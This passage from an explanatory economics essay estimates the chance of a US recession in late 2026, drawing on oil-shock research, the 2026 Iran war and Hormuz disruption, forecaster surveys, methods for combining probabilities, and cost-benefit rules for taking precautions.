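|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| 10th percentile | −1.44 | 0.63 |
| Median | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| 90th percentile | +0.30 | 0.30 |

Only the change at the 10th percentile is clearly different from zero. As with financial stress in growth-at-risk models, bad outcomes get much worse while the typical outcome hardly changes.

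The same rise in risk also increased the yearly chance of a new economic disaster from about 2 to 9 percent. But these figures are a poor guide to the chance of an ordinary US recession. The disasters are long, severe slumps, many of them during the world wars, and most of the countries had far more fighting on their own soil than the United States did.

### Oil prices and recessions

Wars can also affect the US economy through the price of oil. In 1983 James Hamilton showed that a sharp rise in crude oil prices had preceded all but one of the US recessions since the Second World War, typically by about nine months. He cautioned that this did not prove that oil caused the recessions. But the correlation was statistically significant even for 1948 to 1972, before the large price rises of the 1970s, and he concluded that oil had contributed to at least some of the recessions.

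Many oil price rises have begun with a conflict. *Historical Oil Shocks* (Hamilton, 2010) reviews the Suez Crisis, the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, the Iranian revolution, the Iran–Iraq War and the first Gulf War. By Hamilton's count, reported in Econbrowser's *Oil shocks and economic recessions* (2011), oil prices rose around the time of 10 of the 11 postwar recessions, all except 1960. Recessions accompanied 11 of 12 oil price episodes, all except 2003. The Washington Examiner's *Oil red alert* (April 2026) cited Hamilton's research and called oil shocks "one of the most reliable signs of recession."

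Hamilton's tally does not establish that an oil shock makes recession 92 percent likely. Its timing is loose, since the price rise that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait came just after the July 1990 business-cycle peak and so cannot have started that recession. Hamilton also had to decide which price rises to count and which to combine into one episode. In 2022 Brent crude, the international benchmark, reached $139 a barrel without a US recession, as Advisor Perspectives' *Oil Shocks & Recessionary Outcomes* (2026) points out.

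Hamilton later proposed a stricter measure of an oil shock, the net oil price increase, which is the percentage by which the price exceeds its highest level of the previous year, or zero if it is below that level. Another version looks back three years. Suppose oil averaged $80, $70, $65 and $60 in the last four quarters. A rise to $75 is a 25 percent jump from the last quarter, but the net increase is zero because the price has recovered only part of its fall from $80. A rise to $100 would be a net increase of 25 percent.

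The estimated effect of oil shocks on the economy depends on how the shocks are measured. *The Role of Oil Price Shocks in Causing U.S. Recessions* found a much larger effect over two years in a model with net price increases than in one that treats all price changes alike. But Federal Reserve Board researchers found no mechanical link between net increases and later recessions, according to Advisor Perspectives, an investment website.

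#### Demand and dependence on oil

Oil prices can rise because the world economy is booming, and booms often end in recession for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. The rise in oil prices would then look like a cause of the recession when it was partly a result of the boom. Hamilton (2009), in *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007-08*, accepts that strong demand and stagnant production, not a supply disruption, drove up prices in those years. He argues that the consequences were still much the same as in earlier shocks, with significant effects on consumer spending and purchases of American cars. This concern about booming demand hardly applies to the 2026 price rise, which followed a physical disruption of supply.

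A second objection is that the US economy now depends less on oil. It uses less than half as much per dollar of GDP as in the early 1970s, and the shale boom turned the country from the largest oil importer into a net exporter, as the blog post Policy Interns' *we know little about post 2012 oil shocks* (2025) notes. Americans use about 20 million barrels a day, so a $30 price rise that lasts a year costs them

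20 million × 365 × $30 ≈ $219 billion,

or about 0.7 percent of GDP. When the country imported much of its oil, a large part of that money went abroad. Now US producers and their shareholders receive most of it. Households that buy fuel still have less to spend on other things, though, and producers may not spend their extra income quickly.

An older Congressional Research Service review, *The Effects of Oil Shocks on the Economy*, reports that a 10 percent rise in oil prices within a quarter reduces output by 0.2 to 1.1 percent over the next year. The table scales this range up to a 50 percent rise, on the rough assumption that the effect grows in proportion. It starts from expected growth of 2 percent and uses normally distributed forecast errors with a typical size of 1.8 points, as in the Fed's error table.

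| Shock | Expected growth over the year (percent) | Chance that GDP falls over the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 13% |
| Large geopolitical shock, Caldara and Iacoviello | 1.7 | 17% |
| 50 percent oil price rise, low estimate | 1.0 | 29% |
| 50 percent oil price rise, high estimate | −3.5 | 97% |

The geopolitical estimate may be too low for a war that disrupts oil supplies. In Caldara and Iacoviello's model, the oil price falls after a typical geopolitical shock, but the actual price rose sharply in 2026.

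### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero, and on March 4 Iran declared the strait closed. A ceasefire began on April 8, but the strait remained largely blocked, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports from April 13.

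On June 17 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The truce broke down on July 8, and attacks on shipping continued into December. The July, September and December prices below come from Al-Monitor's *Oil prices climb to $85 as US-Iran attacks intensify, Hormuz traffic stalls* (2026), Somasekhar's *Brent crude oil rises above $100 a barrel* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

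| Date in 2026 | Brent crude (dollars a barrel) |
|---|---|
| End of January | 71 |
| March 8 | above 100 |
| Peak after the strait closed | 126 |
| Mid-July, after the truce broke down | 85 |
| September 9, during a new wave of attacks | 101 |
| December 2 | 95 |

Brent had not been above $100 for four years, so the peak was at least 26 percent higher than any price in the previous three years. Hamilton's measure uses averages over longer periods, which would make the net increase smaller. The return to $101 in September would not count as a net increase, because the price was still below its peak from earlier in the year.

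Oil exports recovered despite the continuing attacks. By mid-October, flows through the Strait of Hormuz were at about 82 percent of their pre-war level, and total Middle Eastern exports were above theirs because producers had moved oil by other routes. In early December several tankers hit mines within days, but Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) reported that analysts at the bank ING still expected a growing oil surplus in 2027.

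### How the panel and the Fed responded

Some forecasters could have answered the Philadelphia Fed's first-quarter survey after the first attacks of the war. The bank had delayed the survey so that forecasters could see GDP figures held up by the government shutdown. It collected answers from February 20 to March 2, and most arrived in the days before the deadline, according to its *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026).

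However, their forecasts show no sign of an oil shock. The median forecast for second-quarter consumer price inflation was 2.7 percent, and it rose to 6.0 percent in the next survey, which closed on May 12 (Philadelphia Fed, *Forecasters See Lower Growth in 2026*, 2026). The first-quarter survey is therefore a reasonable baseline for the panel's view before the war.

| Forecast (percent) | First-quarter survey | Second-quarter survey | Third-quarter survey |
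|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a negative quarter, 2026:Q3 | 21.9 | 25.1 | 13.3 |
| Risk of a negative quarter, 2026:Q4 | 22.7 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| Risk of a negative quarter, 2027:Q1 | 23.6 | 25.7 | 21.5 |
| Growth in 2026:Q4 (annual rate) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Unemployment in 2026:Q4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| PCE inflation over 2026 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Between the first two surveys, the panel's risk estimates for these quarters rose by only 2 or 3 percentage points. In May 2025, when forecasters feared tariffs, the panel put the risk for the following quarter at 36.1 percent. Between the same two surveys, the panel cut its growth forecasts for the third and fourth quarters of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points. Because these are annual rates, the cuts add up to a loss of about 0.2 percent of GDP. That is close to Caldara and Iacoviello's estimate of 0.3 percent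 and well below even the low estimate for a 50 percent oil price rise.

The forecasters treated the war mainly as a cause of temporarily higher prices. They left their 2027 forecast for consumer price inflation at 2.5 percent. But they raised their forecast for the three-month Treasury bill rate in late 2026 from 3.2 to 3.6 percent, which suggests they expected the Fed to cut rates less.

A small rise in the average recession risk can still reflect a serious danger. Suppose a longer closure of the strait would have raised the risk for the third quarter to 70 percent, and that the risk would otherwise have stayed at 21.9 percent. The panel's 25.1 percent then implies about a 7 percent chance of a longer closure. If a longer closure would have raised the risk to only 40 percent, the implied chance is about 18 percent. The survey doesn't show which of these views the forecasters held. Good news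 about other parts of the economy may also have offset some of the war's effect on their estimates.

The Fed's policymakers responded in much the same way. Between March and June, their median projection for PCE inflation in 2026 rose by the same amount as the panel's forecast, while their median for growth fell by only 0.2 percentage point. Their median for unemployment fell slightly, so they did not expect the war to cause many job losses. These changes do not measure the war's whole effect on their outlook, because policymakers made the March projections more than two weeks after it began, when oil had already passed $100 a barrel.

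### Growth since the war began

GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 4.3 percent in the third, according to BEA figures listed by the Atlanta Fed. Unemployment fell from 4.3 percent in the first quarter to about 4.1 percent by September. By then, Federal Reserve policymakers had slightly raised their median growth forecast for 2026.

The usual signs of damage from an oil shock did not appear. Consumer spending grew, after inflation, at annual rates of 3.8 and 4.2 percent in the second and third quarters. Business investment in equipment grew at rates of 13.4 and 21.8 percent, although geopolitical shocks normally reduce investment. But the AI boom was raising investment for unrelated reasons, and growth might have been even higher without the war.

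The economy's continued growth is strong evidence against the highest estimates of the damage from oil. If a 50 percent rise in oil prices cut output by 5.5 percent over a year, the economy would have needed an extraordinary boom to keep growing at these rates. A loss of 1 percent or less fits the figures much better.

But a recession could still follow. Counting from March, Hamilton's typical lag of nine months ends in December 2026, and because that lag is an average, a recession that began in early 2027 would also fit the historical pattern. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reported that real consumption was roughly flat over the latest two months. The Fed also raised interest rates in September, when inflation was well above its target, and higher rates take time to slow the economy. According to the Congressional Research Service review, raising rates after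 an oil shock deepens the loss of output, while cutting them adds to inflation.

The episode also can't show what a longer closure would have done. Imagine a reader in mid-March who saw a 25 percent chance that the strait would stay closed for the rest of the year. She put the risk of a recession within 12 months at 50 percent in that case and at 16 percent, the historical rate during expansions, if it reopened. Her overall estimate would have been

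0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.16 ≈ 25 percent.

Traffic recovered, so there was no way to check her 50 percent estimate of the chance of recession after a long closure. A single reopening also can't show whether a 25 percent chance of a long closure was too high. If she had put that chance at 60 percent, her overall recession estimate would have been 36 percent. Her estimate depended at least as much on how long Iran could keep ships out of the strait as on what expensive oil does to the US economy, and economic forecasters have no special expertise in the first question.

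## How should a reader combine the survey, the Fed's projections and the risk of shocks?

In early December 2026, a reader who combined these sources could reasonably have put the chance of a US recession starting within 12 months at about 16 percent, the historical rate for years of expansion. Several of the inputs are judgments, and reasonable changes to them give estimates from about 10 to 25 percent.

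The estimate is the probability that the NBER will date a business-cycle peak to a month between December 2026 and November 2027. It starts from figures that were public on December 3, then incorporates the December 4 jobs report.

### From the base rate to a first estimate

Recessions have begun in about 14 percent of years since late 1968. The economy was growing in late 2026, so the 16 percent rate for years of expansion is the better starting point. Spread evenly, that is 8 percent for each six-month period.

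A reader can use the survey to adjust only the first of those halves, because the panel's probabilities have shown no skill three or four quarters ahead. Each reading is best compared with the panel's usual one, since the panel has overstated the risk on average. In its third-quarter survey, the Philadelphia Fed reported risks of 20.0 percent for the last quarter of 2026 and 21.5 percent for the first quarter of 2027. The panel's averages at those horizons, in Lahiri and Wang's data, were 19.7 and 18.7 percent, so the readings were 2 and 15 percent above average. Weighting these two differences by the panel's past skill scores at each horizon, 0.19 and 0.06, gives a combined reading about 5 percent above average.

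A reader who gave all four quarters equal weight would raise the full-year risk from 16 to about 18 percent, a relative increase of 14 percent. Most of that increase would come from the two most distant quarters. The November survey is newer and covers early 2027 at a shorter horizon, so its figures are better for repeating this exercise. Chinn described the result as a low probability of negative growth, which gives no reason for a larger increase.

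The next adjustment, which is a judgment, lowers the recession risk for the first six months by one-fourth, because the economy would have had to turn down suddenly for a recession to begin within a few months. BEA put third-quarter growth at 4.3 percent, unemployment was 4.1 percent in October, and on December 3 the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of fourth-quarter growth was 2.7 percent. A bigger cut would be hard to defend, because BEA reported growth of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2007 and a recession began that December.

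The second six months get no such cut. According to ifeng, most economists expected the Fed to raise interest rates two or three more times in the following four months, and higher rates take time to slow the economy. The first estimate is therefore

8 × 1.05 × 0.75 + 8 ≈ 14 percent.

A reader can use the Fed's median projections to check the most likely path. In September policymakers projected growth of 2.4 percent over 2027, with unemployment flat at 4.1 percent, and the medians published on December 9 changed both figures by only 0.1 point. A 14 percent recession risk fits that outlook, because an expansion is still by far the most likely outcome. If the medians had shown unemployment rising by half a point or more, the reader should have rechecked the earlier steps. This check can mislead, since the December 2022 medians showed unemployment rising by almost a full point and no recession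 followed.

The medians show the most likely outcome, so average growth across all outcomes, including a recession, is lower. If GDP fell by 1.5 percent in a recession, a 14 percent recession risk would put average growth at about 1.9 percent.

### Averaging several estimates

A reader with several estimates of the same risk can average the probabilities or average their log-odds. The odds of an event with probability P are P ÷ (1 − P), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If one source gives 10 percent and another gives 40 percent, the plain average is 25 percent. Their log-odds are −2.20 and −0.41, which average −1.30. Converting back gives

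1 ÷ (1 + e^1.30) ≈ 21 percent.

The plain average and the log-odds average differ more when one source is very confident. For forecasts of 1 and 40 percent, the plain average is 20.5 percent and the log-odds average gives 7.6 percent. A forecast of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so one careless zero would make the combined log-odds estimate zero. The plain average is safer for a reader who can't check how carefully each source chose its numbers.

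Combined forecasts usually beat single ones. John Bates and Clive Granger showed in 1969 that combining two forecasts of airline passenger numbers could produce smaller errors than either forecast alone. In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed more than 200 studies and found that combining generally improved accuracy, and that a simple average often did as well as more elaborate weights. In 2013 Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann tried many weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. They found that few beat the simple average for growth or unemployment, and warned that the gains they found might not last.

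Most of that research concerns point forecasts. An average of probabilities can also be too cautious when the forecasters know different things. Suppose the base rate is 16 percent, and two forecasters each raise their estimate to 30 percent for unrelated reasons, one because of bank lending and the other because of layoffs. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25. Together they multiply the odds by about 5, which gives a probability of 49 percent, while any average of the two forecasts is 30 percent. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that, more generally, a weighted average of different, well-calibrated probabilities is badly calibrated.

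Some researchers adjust average probabilities away from 50 percent, closer to 0 or 100. This is probably a mistake for US recessions, because forecasters' errors are so closely correlated that two forecasts of 30 percent mostly reflect the same evidence.

The yield curve gives a more independent estimate. Pringle reported that the yield-curve model put recession risk for October 2027 at 12.4 percent, which is about 3 percent above the historical average, or roughly 16.5 percent on the scale used here. Averaging that equally with the first estimate gives about 15 percent by either method. The model should get less than equal weight because of its false alarm for 2024, and at a quarter of the total weight it would add only about half a point. The worked estimate leaves it out and stays at 14 percent.

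### Adding a shock

A reader who worries about a particular event can bring it in with the formula

P = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where p is the chance that the shock happens, a is the recession risk if it does, and b is the recession risk if it does not. With a 10 percent chance of a shock, a 60 percent recession risk after it and a 12 percent risk without it,

P = 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.168,

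or 16.8 percent. Even a shock that would make recession more likely than not adds less than 5 points, because it probably won't happen.

The values of p and a must refer to the same event. Forecasts of an end to the AI boom show how easily they can refer to different ones. EconoTimes reported that Capital Economics expected a pullback without a recession. But according to Dong's *The Ultimate AI Crash Scenario* (2026), Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard expected the S&P 500 to fall by 30 percent, erasing about $20 trillion of share value. He also expected the end of the spending boom to cut US GDP by about 2 percent and cause a mild recession.

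The two forecasts differ partly because a pullback is not a crash. A reader might give a pullback a 40 percent chance and put the recession risk after it at 20 percent. With b at 12 percent, the result is 15 percent. A crash with a 10 percent chance and a 60 percent recession risk gives 17 percent. But combining the probability of the pullback with the damage from the crash gives

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.12 ≈ 31 percent,

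which describes neither event.

Perkins thought the boom would most likely end in early 2028, outside the 12 months. A reader who finds his account convincing should raise *a* for an AI crash, but raise *p* only for the chance that the crash comes early.

### Counting the same shock twice

The formula gives the right answer only if b leaves out the shock, but most published probabilities include it. When a forecaster reports a 12 percent recession risk, that figure already includes some chance of a war, a market crash or any other shock she has thought of.

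Suppose her 12 percent already assumes a 10 percent chance of the shock and a 60 percent recession risk after it. The risk without the shock is then not 12 percent but

b = (0.12 − 0.10 × 0.60) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 6.7 percent.

With b set to 6.7 percent, the formula gives 12 percent, as it should. A reader who used 12 percent for b would count the shock twice and get 16.8 percent, overstating the risk by 4.8 points.

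Adding something is justified only when the reader thinks the shock is more likely, or more harmful, than the forecaster assumed. If her 12 percent assumed only a 5 percent chance, b is about 9.5 percent, and raising p to 10 percent gives an estimate of 14.5 percent. When only p changes, there is a shortcut:

change in the estimate = (new p − old p) × (a − b).

Base rates have the same problem, because past recessions include those that shocks caused. To adjust the first estimate of 14 percent, the reader has to guess how much shock risk it already contains. The worked estimate assumes a 10 percent yearly chance of a severe shock and a 50 percent recession risk after one. Together these imply about three recessions from such shocks in 58 years. The oil embargo of 1973, the Iranian revolution and the pandemic make that a plausible number, but both inputs are judgments. They give

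b = (0.14 − 0.10 × 0.50) ÷ 0.90 = 10 percent.

There were reasons to put p above its usual level in December 2026. Ships were again hitting mines near the Strait of Hormuz, and AI investment depended increasingly on borrowed money. Econbrowser noted that the largest cloud companies planned to invest $500 billion more in 2027 than in 2026, and that financing could suffer larger shocks than forecasters' main projections assumed. However, Gulf oil exports had recovered, and the macroeconomists in the *Financial Times* and Booth School survey did not expect a recession soon.

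Raising p from 10 to 15 percent gives

0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 16 percent.

Strong recent data lowered the estimate by about 2 points and the unusual dangers raised it by about as much, so it is back at the historical rate for expansions.

### How much the judgments matter

The next table changes one input at a time and repeats the calculation. The last row changes all four together.

| Input (value used above) | Lower-risk value | Estimate | Higher-risk value | Estimate |
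|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in expansions (16%) | 10% | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| Cut for recent data, first six months (a quarter) | A half | 14% | None | 18% |
| Chance of a severe shock (15%) | 10% | 14% | 25% | 20% |
| Recession risk after the shock (50%) | 30% | 15% | 80% | 18% |
| All four | – | 8% | – | 30% |

The base rate matters most, and choosing it takes judgment, although it looks like the most objective input. Four recessions have begun since the end of 1982, a rate of about 10 percent per year of expansion, compared with about 20 percent a year since 1854. Readers will choose a figure nearer 10 percent if they believe the modern economy is steadier, and nearer 20 percent if they think the last four decades were lucky.

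The four inputs are probably not all wrong in the same direction, so a range of about 10 to 25 percent is more reasonable than 8 to 30 percent.

### What the December jobs report changed

The payroll figure in the December 4 jobs report looked like the start of a recession, but the unemployment rate didn't. Payrolls fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from September and October. The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, because about 178,000 people left the labour force.

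Economists read the jobs report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" and argued that employers could not hire because so few people were available. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak". The labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year, which supports Weinberg's point that the economy no longer needs many new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. Slow wage growth fits his account less well, because employers who are short of workers usually have to offer more, yet hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year, less than prices.

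The fall in payrolls was also small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described payrolls as "essentially unchanged", according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026), and the bureau's margin of error for a monthly change is more than 100,000 jobs. The Philadelphia Fed's panel had expected growth of only about 66,000 jobs a month in the fourth quarter, so the report was less surprising to anyone who had started from that forecast.

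A reader can update the estimate by multiplying its odds by the probability of the news if a recession is coming, divided by its probability if one isn't. A 16 percent probability means odds of 0.19. Suppose the reader judges that a payroll figure this weak is 1.3 times as likely in a year when a recession begins as in a year when none does, and that a fall in unemployment is 0.8 times as likely.

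| News | Ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November payrolls alone | 1.3 | 20% |
| November payrolls and unemployment | 1.3 × 0.8 | 17% |
| A later anxious index above 35 percent | 3 | 36% |
| A later signal from the Sahm rule | 10 | 66% |

The full jobs report moves the estimate of recession risk by less than one point, while the headline about job losses alone would have moved it by four. The Atlanta Fed's estimate of fourth-quarter growth fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent the same day. The jobs report caused that drop, so a reader who raised the recession risk for both would again be counting the same news twice. Economists still expected the Fed to raise interest rates (Global News, *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike*, 2026).

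Through 2004, anxious index readings above 35 percent were about five times as common before a quarter of falling output as before a quarter of growth. The ratio used here is only 3 because the index gave false alarms in 2022–23 and 2025. The Sahm rule's ratio also allows for its false signal in 2024.

A clear rise in unemployment would therefore change the estimate most. Jacobs also found that such news matters most when professionals revise their growth forecasts. After the November figure, the Sahm reading was −0.03, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 7* (2026). The three-month average unemployment rate was about 4.07 percent, so reaching the threshold would take something like 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8 percent in successive months.

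### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Whether to act on a 15 percent risk depends on what the precaution costs and how much it would save. If C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would avoid in a recession, taking it is worthwhile on average when P × L is greater than C, or

P > C ÷ L.

Suppose a small manufacturer can arrange a credit line for $20,000 in fees. In a recession, the line would save it from selling equipment at a loss of $400,000. The line is worth arranging if the risk of recession is above 20,000 ÷ 400,000, or 5 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, the average saving is $60,000, three times the fees, so the company should arrange the credit.

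The same company is also considering a new factory. Postponing it for a year would cost $3 million in lost profit but avoid a $10 million loss if a recession came, so the threshold for postponing is a 30 percent risk of recession. At a risk of 15 percent, postponing would save only $1.5 million on average, less than the $3 million it costs, so the company should go ahead with the factory.

Both decisions are the same at 10 percent and at 25 percent, so the company doesn't need a more exact estimate. Precision matters only when the threshold lies inside the range. If postponing the factory cost $1.6 million, the threshold would be 16 percent, and small changes in the inputs would reverse the decision. The company could then look for a cheaper option, such as ordering the equipment with the longest delivery time and deciding about the rest in the spring.

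L includes only what the precaution would save. If the bank were 50 percent likely to withdraw the credit line in a recession, the expected saving would fall to $200,000 and the threshold would rise to 10 percent. The rule also gives every dollar equal weight, which is reasonable for a large company but not for a family living on one salary. Losing $10,000 just after losing a job hurts much more than spending $10,000 in a good year, so a family may sensibly save more even when the risk is below C ÷ L.
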